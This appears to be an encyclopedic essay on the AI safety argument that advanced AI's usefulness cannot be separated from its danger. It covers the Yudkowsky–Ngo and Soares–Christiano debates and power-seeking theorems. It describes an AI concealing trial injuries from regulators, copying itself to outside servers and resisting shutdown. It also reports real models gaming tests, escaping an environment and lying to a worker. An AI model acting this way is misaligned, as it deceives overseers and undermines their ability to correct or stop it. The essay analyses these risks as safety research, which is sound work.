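# The argument that what makes advanced AI useful is what makes it dangerous

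## What the argument claims

The inseparability claim, a thesis in AI safety, holds that an advanced AI cannot stay useful if its designers remove the cognition that makes it dangerous. Its supporters, including the AI theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue that people mostly want advanced AI to find ways of achieving results that nobody yet knows how to achieve, and that the same ability would let it find ways around the people in charge. Many safety proposals try to get the results of planning from a system that does not plan. These proposals are unlikely to work if the claim is true, but if it is false, developers could build a safer kind of AI.

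### Consequentialist cognition

The argument concerns consequentialist cognition, which means choosing actions by their predicted results. The term shares its name with a school of ethics but has nothing to do with morality. Arbital, a wiki for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI alignment, lists four requirements: predicting the outcomes of possible actions, ranking those outcomes, searching for actions that lead to the high-ranked ones, and outputting those actions. People do this constantly. For example, they usually go to the airport to get to another city.

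A chess program does all four on a small scale. It works out the positions that could follow from each legal move and each reply, scores those positions, searches for the line of play that leads to the best score the opponent cannot prevent, and plays the first move of that line. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky describes IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as "aiming" for checkmate in this sense, without suggesting that it desired anything. The third step is called plan search, which means generating many candidate plans and keeping those predicted to reach a target.

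Deep Blue was harmless because it could predict and make only chess moves. Human plans cross from one domain to another. In Arbital's example, someone makes a chess move to win a game, which wins them a tournament, and they use the prize money to rent a car and drive to the supermarket for milk. If an AI could follow chains like that, its search for ways to do its task would also cover its operators, its power supply and other people's property.

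Some systems get much of the effect without the four parts. A program that learns the video game Pong may repeat paddle movements that won points before, without predicting what the ball will do. That works while the game stays the same. The inseparability claim concerns work in which the situation keeps changing and old responses are no longer enough.

A more exact definition of aiming at an outcome comes from Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Misalignment and Catastrophe*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares also work. It uses mutual information (MI), a measure of how much knowing one thing reveals about another. Let *a* be the AI's early actions, *s* the later state of the world, and *g* whether the AI achieved its goal. The goal is consequentialist if, for some small ε,

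MI(*a*; *g* | *s*) ≤ ε.

With a consequentialist goal, once an observer knows the outcome, learning what the AI did along the way adds almost nothing about whether it succeeded. With a constraint, an observer who knows the early actions and circumstances learns almost nothing more from the eventual outcome about whether the AI kept to the rule. "Cure the patient" is a consequentialist goal, and "never state a falsehood" is a constraint. Many tasks combine the two. In chess, for example, checkmate is the goal and the rules for moving pieces are constraints.

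### Agents, tools and oracles

An agent is an AI system that chooses and takes actions over many steps to bring about an outcome. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) tests for agency by behaviour alone, based on whether a system keeps steering toward its target despite obstacles. This is close to what Soares calls wanting in the behaviourist sense. A tool AI computes and reports information while people decide and act. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions.

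Tool AIs and oracles leave action to people, but the machine may still do the planning. Arbital points out that many proposals for using an oracle involve asking it for a plan, which people then carry out.

Outcome-based training is reinforcement learning that rewards a model for the final result of its actions. A coding model trained this way is rewarded when its program passes the tests, however it got the program to pass.

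### Instrumental convergence

The worry about planners predates today's language models. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, warned that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself and try to steal resources unless it was very carefully designed. In the paper behind the talk, Omohundro (2008) called such tendencies "drives" and expected them in any advanced system whose designers did not explicitly counteract them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought the word misleading, since a person can have excellent reasons to file a tax return without any drive to do it, and restated the idea as a claim about reasons. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI connected the idea to usefulness. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, used the phrase "double-edged sword" to describe the ability to find plans that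 programmers never imagined.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that very different final goals give an agent reasons to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example that a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. A robot that makes paperclips or proves theorems also has to stay in operation to do its task.

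Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, attached conditions that popular versions of the argument tend to drop. An agent has a reason to preserve itself if its goal extends into the future and its survival would help achieve that goal. It has a reason to pursue resources if it can get them easily and use them, but the effort may not be worthwhile if it lacks the technology or has equally strong rivals. The agent will act on these reasons only if it notices them and nothing else in its goals outweighs them. Researchers have since proved theorems about when optimal behaviour involves seeking power, though *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that the step from avoiding shutdown to disempowering people still lacks an extended argument.

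*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) objects to Omohundro's chess robot example on the grounds that a chess program's goals have no meaning outside its search space. This is surely correct about chess programs, which search through board positions that don't include an off switch. The objection weakens Omohundro's argument only if useful AI can stay within similarly narrow search spaces, and much of the dispute is about whether it can.

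### A treatment for a billion people

Suppose a company asks an AI to develop a treatment for a new disease and get it to a billion people. Parts of the job need little planning. A system that predicts the shape of a viral protein, or estimates how tightly each of a million molecules will bind to it, answers one kind of question over and over. Even strong supporters of the inseparability claim accept that some useful work may be this simple. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, a page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book on AI risk, allows that Alzheimer's disease might yield to some simple drug discoveries.

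Other parts are harder to treat as a list of questions. The best candidate may damage the liver in animals, and someone then has to decide whether to modify it, lower the dose or start again. The outbreak may fade in the country where the trial was about to begin. A factory may be unable to get an ingredient, a health ministry may refuse to import the drug, and half the people who need it may live far from a refrigerator. The company does not know the right steps in advance, so it can only describe the result it wants. Barnett and Gillen call tasks specified this way outcome-oriented, and they contrast telling someone to bake a cake with giving them the exact recipe.

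Now let the target be a billion people treated within five years, and let the search produce three plans, with invented figures for their chances:

| Plan | Predicted chance of reaching the target |
| --- | --- |
| Run full trials and send the regulator every result | 55% |
| Run the same trials and leave the liver injuries out of the file | 70% |
| Leave out the injuries, and also place copies of the AI on outside servers in case the company halts the project | 74% |

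Ranking plans by outcome alone puts the worst one first, with no malice involved. The target counts people treated but not people harmed, and the regulator and the company's power to stop the work both count as things that lower the odds of success. A plan to buy up ingredients that other hospitals depend on could rank higher for the same reasons. Soares made this point about a machine told to cure cancer, whose instructions would not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects.

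Forbidding the omission of data would not solve the problem, because a trial could stop a month before liver injuries usually appear and produce a complete, accurate file with no injuries in it. Arbital calls this the nearest unblocked strategy. When designers block one strategy, the next-best is often a very similar one that they did not think to block. Taylor et al. (2016) wanted to instruct a machine to cure Parkinson's disease "without doing anything drastic", and reported that naive attempts to write such a condition formally usually end up rewarding unintended behaviour.

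The figures in the table could have been different, though. If regulators audit trial records well, leaving out the injuries lowers the chance of approval, and the honest plan ranks first. Harmful plans rank high only where they would work. How often they rank high depends on the task, the safeguards around it and how well the AI can predict both, so it can't be determined from a definition of planning.

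The inseparability claim is only that the company could not remove the AI's planning and still get the treatment to a billion people. This leaves open whether people can manage the danger. The company might give the AI a better target, train it to respect constraints, check its plans or restrict what it can access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as distinct properties and recommends research on limiting autonomy, for example by confining an agent to a sandbox. Barnett and Gillen write that constraints on behaviour are "not ruled out", although they think current methods are unlikely to instil the right ones. They also accept that an AI that writes relatively simple code can be both useful and safe.

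### Three forms of the claim

Supporters give three arguments that the usefulness of advanced AI is inseparable from its danger. Each requires different evidence, and a result that refutes one can leave the others intact.

The same-cognition form places the danger in the search for plans. A search for plans that reach a target also finds harmful ones, because they reach it too. This is true no matter who carries out the plan. In the dialogue *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, one speaker attributes the problem to "the actual raw difficulty of the search" and says it is a mistake to attribute it to the AI that decides and acts. An oracle asked how to win approval for the drug could return the plan with the shortened trial, and a person would then have to spot the flaw, perhaps in a document thousands of pages long.

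A system would count against this form of the argument if it solved new and difficult problems about as well as an unrestricted planner, and people who deliberately tried to get harmful plans out of it failed. So would evidence that problems like the treatment can be solved without searching over outcomes. Existing work on removing capabilities is far from showing either. The Singapore Consensus reports that machine unlearning, which deletes selected capabilities from a trained model, can make models safer but loses some good uses of what it deletes. Deleting planning would probably lose more, because far more good uses involve planning than involve any single hazardous subject.

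The training version of the argument holds that selecting AI for success on long tasks also selects for stubborn pursuit of goals. A model in outcome-based training meets thousands of obstacles, such as a failed experiment, a full disk, or a login that does not work. Only attempts that get around the obstacle earn the reward, and training strengthens whatever produced them. Unless the reward distinguishes a technical fault from a person's refusal, the model learns to get around both. Karnofsky adds that human judges can reward only what they see, so an AI that misleads them into a good rating gets reinforced for it. This is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

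Yudkowsky and Soares say in their supplement that they are unsure where the need for persistence begins. They think a cure for cancer is more likely than one for Alzheimer's to require a driven AI, and a cure for ageing more likely still. Karnofsky's essay assumes that developers take no specific countermeasures, so it describes a default and leaves open how easily they could change it. The training form of the argument would lose its support if models trained on ever longer tasks kept improving but remained just as ready to stop when told and to accept a refusal, even when they had no sign that anyone was watching. If a different training method reached the same skill without rewarding final results, the training form might still be true of outcome-based training, but developers could avoid the problem by using the other method.

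Proponents of the competition form concede the most to critics. They accept that a restricted system may be possible, but argue that it will be less useful and that less restricted systems will displace it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes roughly this position, arguing that high-level cognitive capability can in theory be separated from agency, but that economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight pushes developers toward autonomous systems. If one company's AI waits for a scientist to approve every step toward the treatment and a rival's works through the night, the rival will probably finish sooner. This form of the argument depends on how much performance a system loses when a given restriction makes it safer. Defenders of Scientist AI, a proposed predictor with no goals of its own, expect to keep that loss small by moving agency into an audited scaffold (ordinary code around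 the model), as *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) explains.

The competition form would be refuted if making AI safer took away almost none of its usefulness on work that customers pay for. It would also be refuted if the loss were large but buyers, insurers or governments chose to accept it, because this form is partly a prediction about people. Karnofsky doubts that the whole world would hold back indefinitely from building more powerful systems once it could. Medicine offers some evidence against the competition form. Skipping clinical trials would make a drug much cheaper and quicker to sell, but in most countries the law has kept untested drugs from driving out tested ones.

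## Arguments from how hard problems get solved

Supporters of the inseparability claim argued for it years before anyone could test it on capable agents. They reasoned from what a difficult task requires of whoever solves it, human or machine, and concluded that anything able to meet those requirements would be dangerous by default. Two long online exchanges, one in 2021 and one in 2023, contain much of that reasoning and some of the best replies to it.

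### Red cars and blue cars

In September 2021, AI researcher Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the difficulty of AI alignment in a chat room, with Nate Soares as moderator. Ngo agreed that people would struggle to align an arbitrarily capable AI, but he was more hopeful about the systems that would come first. He suggested that a system trained mainly to predict the world would by default lack much of the machinery that people use to pursue goals, so it might understand the world better than any human while being much less of an agent.

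Yudkowsky answered that nobody can build a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones, because the two skills have almost everything in common. A designer might get the system to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still be able to. He thought that scientific research and taking over the world overlap in a similar way, since both require predicting what actions will do in a complicated world and choosing the ones that lead to a particular result.

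The comparison explains the claim but doesn't support it, because paint obviously has nothing to do with driving, while the overlap between research and seizing power is in dispute. Ngo pointed to GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, as some evidence that the overlap is smaller than Yudkowsky thought, because it could do a range of reasoning tasks without being much of an agent. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 combined a vast number of memorised, shallow patterns, and he doubted that making such models bigger would be enough to produce general intelligence.

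Yudkowsky agreed that a system might prove theorems far beyond human ability without being an agent. He worried about the step from mathematics to science. A computer can check a formal proof, but people have to judge a scientific result. Scientists also form hypotheses about the real world and design experiments to distinguish between them, and designing an experiment is a kind of planning. An AI that only analysed data collected by others, such as the records of a particle collider, would fall somewhere between proving theorems and doing science of this kind.

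Ngo thought a system could have a limited ability to reason about its own effects on the world. He imagined an AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days, which would do them very well but lose track of what it was doing after a week. Yudkowsky considered such limits a sensible precaution but didn't trust them to hold. He recalled that Transformer-XL, an earlier language model, was trained on sequences of roughly 380 tokens (small chunks of text) but could handle about 4,000.

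Much of their remaining disagreement came from how much each man needed AI to do. Yudkowsky said he could build a very safe system if one that did as little as a rock could save the world. But he expected that within three months to two years of the first artificial general intelligence, other groups would have systems able to destroy the world. He therefore thought the first developers would have to use theirs to prevent this, which he calls a pivotal act. His usual example, which he said he did not plan to carry out, was a swarm of self-replicating machines that melts the world's AI chips.

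Ngo expected early systems to create wealth, produce scientific advances and help with alignment research, in a world where people took the prospect of artificial general intelligence much more seriously. Someone could accept everything Yudkowsky said about chip-melting machines and still expect a safe AI to be enormously useful in medicine. The inseparability claim therefore depends on which uses matter, and Yudkowsky's standard for usefulness is far higher than most customers' would be.

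### The danger in the plan

Ngo then asked about a system that makes better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to read. Yudkowsky asked where the extra safety would come from. If an AI designs a molecular machine, the laboratory makes the same thing whether the AI sends it the DNA sequence directly or a person reads the sequence and retypes it into an email.

He suggested picturing a device with no mind at all, a broken time machine that happens to output whatever leads to more paperclips. If killing its builders would lead to more paperclips, that is a fact about the world, and a strong enough search will find it whether or not the searcher cares about anything.

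Soares, in notes on the discussion, described a plan for starting a company that would succeed almost every time it was used. Such a plan would need instructions for responding to whatever competitors did, perhaps including ways to find their psychological weaknesses. It would be alarming no matter who or what wrote it. Soares thought this would still be true if people and an AI revised the plan together as events unfolded, because they would still have to get past every obstacle.

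Ngo replied by distinguishing a system that works out what would achieve a goal in a situation described to it from one that chooses what to say to achieve a goal of its own. Yudkowsky partly accepted the distinction, agreeing that the first kind would be noticeably less dangerous if anyone could build it. But an operator could describe the real world to it as though it were hypothetical, and the unchanged system would then produce plans as dangerous as those of the second kind.

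This concession matters more than Yudkowsky allowed. A plan can be harmful because the AI is trying to manipulate its readers, or because a harmful step happens to work. A planner with no goals of its own removes the danger of manipulation. In the example of the treatment for a billion people, the company could ask the planner how a plan might injure patients, or what a hostile regulator would object to. The planner would have no motive to hide the answer, but the company would still have to think of asking.

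Ngo also wondered whether training could produce an AI that spends 99% of its thinking on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that an AI designing molecular machines is lethal if it spends even 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. That may be right about such an AI, but it is much less obviously right about a system that helps schedule clinical trials, because people would have a better chance of noticing and surviving that system's schemes.

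### Counting the plans

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a fictionalised conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, tries to make the argument without mentioning agents. It describes a hypothetical list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by the chance of success. Most of the plans fail, and most of those that succeed involve acquiring resources and power, as instrumental convergence would suggest. Most ways of acquiring power harm people, because "acceptable to people" is a complicated condition that few plans meet by chance. On this argument, a researcher who asks an oracle for 100 plans would be wrong to expect half of them to be reasonable.

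How far an approved plan can be trusted depends heavily on the proportion of working plans that are acceptable. As an invented example, suppose reviewers approve every acceptable plan and catch 99% of the harmful ones. If half of all working plans are acceptable, about 99% of the plans they approve will be too. If only one in a thousand is acceptable, then from 100,000 working plans the reviewers will approve 100 acceptable ones and 999 harmful ones, so about nine in ten approved plans will be harmful.

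Nobody knows the real proportion, and it depends on how the AI comes up with candidate plans. A language model has learned from human writing, in which plans for developing a drug usually involve trials and regulators, so it does not draw plans at random from everything physically possible. Wentworth's list is a better guide to a search that goes far beyond human examples, which might be necessary if human plans were not good enough.

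One reader of the dialogue doubted that the rarity of good plans was much of an obstacle. Picking out a one-in-a-hundred plan takes about 7 bits of information, and picking out a one-in-ten-billion plan takes about 33, only about five times as many. Another reader pointed out that if one plan in 100 million is good and a person needs ten hours to assess each, finding a good one would take over 100,000 years.

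That calculation assumes that reviewers learn nothing until they find a good plan, which is not how machine learning works. People can say which of two bad plans is less bad, and training can move towards the better one. Researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip this way. But feedback selects for plans that people rate highly, a problem Ngo himself had raised in his discussion with Yudkowsky. People can tell whether a backflip is right by looking at it, but a drug application that looks right may contain an error.

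Ngo objected that the dialogue proved too much. He replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks: beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous open problem in mathematics), founding a billion-dollar company, and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure for each task, but it plainly fails for chess, and Ngo was willing to grant it for taking over the galaxy. The structure alone therefore can't show whether the argument holds for curing cancer. He wanted to know how agentic the *first* AI able to do each task would be, because a highly agentic AI might do terrible things when given almost any task, including curing cancer.

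One reply was that the danger grows with how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis and founding a company are both hard, but only founding a company is entangled with the world. Ngo thought this made sense but asked why the line between safe and dangerous tasks should fall at any particular level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level.

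Another commenter looked for a task that would clearly require dangerous abilities. The commenter suggested that a specialised program might earn a billion dollars by trading shares, but that running a company that sold a real product against strong competitors would require outwitting people. A system that did this could easily notice that it could outwit people in general. By this test, screening molecules for the treatment looks safe, but negotiating with suppliers and health ministries does not.

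The two men also drew opposite lessons from human evolution. Ngo observed that evolution shaped human brains to survive and compete, and hardly at all to do science. An AI trained for science might therefore surpass people at science well before it could match them at gaining power. Yudkowsky observed that humans can build nuclear power stations even though evolution selected their brains for tasks like chipping stone handaxes and outwitting rivals, so training on one thing can also produce very different abilities. Human history fits both readings, since evolution produced humans only once. Developers, however, can train models on different tasks and compare what else they learn.

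### Rules for the treatment

If the danger lies in the search, the obvious remedy is to tell the search what to leave out. The company developing the treatment might try these rules:

| Rule | A harmful plan it allows | A reasonable plan it forbids |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The drug must not injure anyone | Refuse it to the frailest patients, who then die of the disease | Use a drug with rare side effects that saves millions |
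| The regulator must receive every result | Bury the liver injuries in 40,000 pages | Leave out a test from a machine that was broken |
| Do not take ingredients that other patients need | Buy the only factory that can process them | Place a normal order during a mild shortage |
| Do not prevent the company from stopping the project | Sign contracts with penalties the company could never afford | Lease a factory for two years |

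In the last row, the penalties and the lease both make stopping more expensive, but to different degrees. How much is acceptable depends on what the company would agree to if it understood the consequences. The other rules have a similar problem, because each requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened and a judgement about which effects matter.

More detailed rules would help up to a point. Yudkowsky argued in the 2021 discussion that a rule book good enough to get results in a complicated world would need an unmanageable number of entries, because it would have to cover every situation its user might meet. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who commented on the discussion, noted that people often prefer to deal with rule-followers, accepting some loss of competence because rule-followers are easier to predict. That preference is slight evidence against the competition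 form of the claim.

Instead of writing rules, the company might have an AI judge the plans. Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about medical ethics, and a good one could probably explain what is wrong with every plan in the middle column. So a machine might be able to apply the rules even though they are hard to write down. But a search for plans the judge approves of will also find bad plans that the judge approves by mistake, and it will find more of them as it tries more plans. Whether the judge can improve as fast as the search depends on the particular systems, so it can't be settled by reasoning about plans in general.

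The rule about stopping has another problem. The plan needs to survive a factory fire, a shortage and a refused permit, yet fail at once if the company changes its mind. Soares compared such a plan to a laser aimed at a small, distant target, with equipment that refocuses the beam in fog and redirects it around mirrors. Shutting the AI down is like scattering the beam, so the designers want equipment that corrects for every disturbance except the ones they cause.

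Yudkowsky said that a workshop group had spent several days trying to describe a system that would let people shut it down without steering them into doing so, and that every proposal failed. A good project manager does something close to this when she works around late deliveries but stops if the board cancels the project. Capable minds can evidently combine persistence with a willingness to be stopped, at least at human levels of ability and under human incentives. Yudkowsky did not claim otherwise. He repeatedly corrected summaries that said he thought a safe design was impossible, explaining that he meant it would not happen by default and that developers were not on course to learn how in time.

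### Soares on wanting

In 2023 Soares turned from plans to the systems that carry them out. By then language models could write essays and code but did badly on long projects, and critics were asking when the people who had predicted goal-seeking agents would admit they were wrong. Soares answered that the models' weakness on long tasks and their apparent lack of desires were more or less the same fact.

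He used "want" in a behaviourist sense, in which an AI wants an outcome if it reliably reaches that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever goes on inside it. An ordinary blender does not want to blend apples in this sense, but one that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in would. This kind of wanting comes in degrees, and even a chess program has some of it.

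Soares starts from the premise that the world is too large for anyone to plan a long project completely in advance. If the treatment project met 30 surprises, and each could turn out in three ways, a complete plan would need about 200 trillion branches. The AI therefore has to notice problems as they arise and find ways around them. Each new route must lead to the original target, or the project would change direction at every obstacle and never get there. He concludes that an AI that succeeds at long tasks must keep returning to a fixed target despite obstacles, which is what he means by wanting.

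Put this way, the conclusion follows almost from the definition, and Soares himself said it felt nearly tautological. To argue that such an AI would be dangerous, he added two claims. The first is that the AI's target need not be the one its developers had in mind. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans came to want good food, warmth and friends, and they later invented birth control. The second is that an AI skilled at removing obstacles would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

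Soares admitted that he gave even less argument for the mismatch between targets than for the link with long tasks. One reader also questioned the evolutionary example, because Egyptians were writing down contraceptive recipes nearly 4,000 years ago. An attentive observer might therefore have noticed the mismatch between genes and desires long before modern birth control. If AI is similar, developers might also notice its mistaken goals while it is still too weak to defend them.

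### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of language models on human feedback, agreed that more powerful systems were more likely to want things. But he thought Soares had greatly overstated the link between wanting things and doing long tasks. His example was a model that can identify which action would best achieve X, for any X. A simple program describes the current situation to the model, carries out the action it recommends, and repeats the process. The combined system can get around obstacles for months, and by Soares's definition it wants X. But if the user replaces X with Y, the same model helps with Y just as readily.

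In a weak sense of "wanting", anything able to finish a long task wants something. Arguments for AI risk need a stronger sense, in which people cannot easily control or test what the AI wants, because only then is the AI likely to undermine its operators' tests and safety measures. Christiano accused Soares of switching between the two senses.

This reply seriously weakens the step from long tasks to resistance. The company could easily redirect Christiano's model, asking it on Monday how to treat a billion people and on Tuesday how to wind the project down, and get good answers to both. But the reply does little to weaken the argument about plans. If the company asks only for the action most likely to reach the target, the model may still recommend hiding the liver injuries.

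Soares had already answered the idea of an oracle that advises one step at a time. He argued that an oracle asked for a long plan can report that it found none or ran out of time, which makes it useless. It can propose running another AI that thinks as events unfold, but then people have to make that AI safe. Or it can ask for constant updates and recommend a single action at a time, perhaps without any reason a person could follow. In this last case, people do little more than carry out its decisions. How much protection they provide depends on whether they understand the steps. For example, a scientist who knows why the model recommends a lower dose can disagree with it.

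Another participant suggested training an AI for a six-month project by having people review an hour of its work at a time. It would learn to take actions that looked sensible to a reviewer, and it would have less reason to care about the result six months later. Large companies already complete long projects with staff who have little interest in the long-term strategy. A critic responded that those staff still want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy their own. Still, wanting to please a reviewer this afternoon is less worrying than wanting a particular outcome next year. The drawback is that an hourly reviewer may reject a strange idea that would have worked, and nobody in the exchange could say how much this would limit what the AI could achieve.

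A participant who sided with Soares conceded that people choose the goals of current agents by writing a prompt, and can mostly follow the agents' intentions by reading the reasoning they write out before acting. He said it would be very good news if that remained true of much more capable systems, but argued that the agents would still want things. Soares had linked long tasks to wanting, and had not said that the wants must be hidden or out of control.

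This defence saves Soares's thesis by making it much less alarming. The main concern becomes whether an AI's wants stay visible and easy to change as it improves. Both sides thought that heavy use of reinforcement learning could prevent this, because a model might pick up goals that nobody put in its prompt, or learn to write reasoning that does not reflect what it is doing. Christiano similarly thought that a system that earns high reward in many kinds of situations might come to want reward itself, or something that usually goes with it, and that the length of its tasks had little to do with this. If he is right, developers should worry more about what they reward than about how long their agents run.

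### The predictions

Several people in the 2023 exchange asked for predictions that could show who was right. Christiano challenged Soares to name a task that AI could not do until it began to want things. He suspected Soares would still be writing the same kind of post after AI had made research ten times faster.

One sceptic of Soares's view gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI could write novels that would win at least half of blind comparisons with novels picked at random from a typical American bookshop. He was 85% confident that, if so, an AI about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Others pointed out that he had not said how to measure "tool-like", even though that was the point in dispute. The date has passed, but even a decisive result on the novels would not settle the second forecast.

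The other side's proposed tests had a similar weakness. One was to train a model only on data from before 1991 and see whether it could arrive independently at later researchers' ideas about what a superintelligent machine should aim for. Success would show impressive original thought, but little about whether the model wanted anything. Another participant predicted that any AI able to trade reliably on its own behalf would clearly have goals, which is nearly true by definition.

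Task length is easier to measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take skilled humans, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4 at about three and a half minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, about the limit of what METR's current tasks can reliably measure. That is more than 200 times the figure for GPT-4, which was the current model when Soares wrote.

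Agents that do such work routinely recover from failed tests and missing files, so they want things in Soares's weak sense, and more so than GPT-4 did. Soares expected this, but almost any agent that could do the work would meet his definition. In ordinary use, the same agents also take on a new goal when a user types one, as Christiano expected. Testing the two views against each other would require measuring whether agents resist correction more as their tasks get longer, with the training method and the agents' general ability held constant. Incidents in which long-running agents got around restrictions are relevant evidence only if they become more frequent per task, because the total would rise anyway as developers run far more agents.

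### Training for effectiveness

Yudkowsky and Soares made the argument again for a general audience in 2025, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The supplement's *Aren't AIs just tools?* starts from the point that engineers grow AIs through training rather than design their behaviour piece by piece, so they can't get a docile tool just by wishing for one. It argues that as training makes AIs more effective, it also tends to make them more driven and more like agents.

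The supplement's examples come from real models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers directly or by changing the tests. Some users reported that it hid these tricks in other files. Training had encouraged this reward hacking, though nobody at Anthropic wanted it. OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. GPT-4 needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA and told a worker that it had a vision impairment.

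These cases are good evidence that training for measurable success can produce behaviour the developers did not intend, but they are weaker evidence of drive. A model that copies the expected answer has taken the quickest way to finish, and better tests would remove the reward for doing so. GPT-4's lie served a task that people had given it, which fits Christiano's picture of an AI that takes its goals from its prompt. It also fits the argument about plans, because the lie was a step that worked.

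*If Anyone Builds It* also cites the companies' own ambitions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, and Microsoft and Google promoted agents at their developer conferences. These ambitions are evidence for the competition form of the claim, but they make the training form harder to test. If developers are deliberately training models to take initiative, the fact that initiative and effectiveness rise together does not show that one requires the other. A fair comparison would need a developer who tried equally hard to make a model effective without making it an agent.

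### How far the reasoning goes

We can tell by reasoning alone that handing a plan to a person does not remove its harmful steps, and that something has to keep steering a long project back towards its goal. We would need more than reasoning to tell whether the part that does the steering would resist a new goal.

To get from there to the inseparability claim, supporters have to assume that the most valuable tasks require a broad search through the real world, and that the skills involved come together. Yudkowsky defended the second assumption by arguing that people who don't know how the mind proves theorems will imagine this skill is more separate from others than it is. Ngo answered that ignorance can also make people lump different skills together. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears might assume that anything able to see could also hear. Because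 ignorance can lead to either mistake, it doesn't favour either side.

Yudkowsky could also point to his record of predictions. In a 2008 debate, the economist Robin Hanson expected AI to need separate training for many domains. GPT-3 later proved more general than even Yudkowsky had argued such systems would be. But Yudkowsky had stressed self-improving AI in the same debate, and he acknowledged in 2021 that capabilities had since grown a great deal without self-improvement. Ngo thought Yudkowsky was again trusting one very general idea too much, this time consequentialism.

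Later progress is just as hard to interpret. Soares wrote in 2021 that systems built from shallow patterns would neither save nor destroy the world, and he admitted that GPT had already surprised him. Language models have since gone from doing minutes of work to doing many hours of it, which suggests that such systems could go further than he thought. But developers achieved this partly by adding large amounts of reinforcement learning, which a supporter could say supplied the depth that GPT-3 lacked.

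Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had not found a way to explain his deeper reasons, and that people might need to work through exercises to understand them. That may be true, but it leaves outsiders with little to check. He was more specific about AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. If designing molecular factories were the same kind of problem as predicting protein shapes, he said, a successor that was just as safe might be able to do it. He didn't believe this, but he counted something similar among the more plausible surprises that could prove him wrong: a system that becomes superb at engineering by combining many shallow patterns, and never learns enough about the wider world to be aware of the people in it.

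## What the mathematics shows

Researchers have tried to turn parts of this reasoning into theorems. None of the best-known theorems proves the inseparability claim, but they make the arguments easier to check, because the assumptions in a proof must be explicit and critics can then ask whether real AI systems meet them.

### Counting goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked how many of an agent's possible goals would give it a reason to keep its options open. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. A reward function *R* gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximizes reward over time.

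Suppose one action leads to shutdown, which the agent can never leave, and another leads to a junction with exits to three other end states. If the rewards for the four end states are independent draws from one continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest. An agent that maximises its average reward over the long run will therefore choose shutdown a quarter of the time. If the junction had 999 exits, it would choose shutdown one time in a thousand.

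The same pattern appears without any probabilities. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 10 to the four end states. Six of them put the 10 on shutdown, and the other 18 put it somewhere else. Turner and colleagues call the full set of rearrangements of a reward function its orbit, and they hold a kind of vote within each orbit. Let *N*(*a*) be the number of rearrangements that make action *a* optimal but not action *b*, and let *N*(*b*) be the number that do the reverse. Action *a* tends to be optimal over *b* if, for every reward function,

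*N*(*a*) ≥ *N*(*b*).

By the main theorem, *a* never loses this vote if, roughly, the long-run outcomes available through *a* include a relabelled copy of those available through *b*. In the example, swapping the labels of shutdown and any one exit produces such a copy.

They define power as the average ability to achieve goals:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*(*s*, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight later rewards get, and E is the average over possible reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for where the agent already is, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and γ is close to 1, shutdown has a POWER of 1/2 and the junction has a POWER of 3/4, the expected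 value of the highest of three draws.

The result applies to the video game Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game ends in a single final state, but a living player can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring system.

The tendency depends on the agent caring about the future. An agent that cared only about its next reward would compare the reward for shutdown with the reward for standing at the junction, and each is equally likely to be higher. The most powerful option also isn't always the best one. Turner and colleagues built a small environment in which one action leads to more POWER than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn rewards, because it is a detour for most goals.

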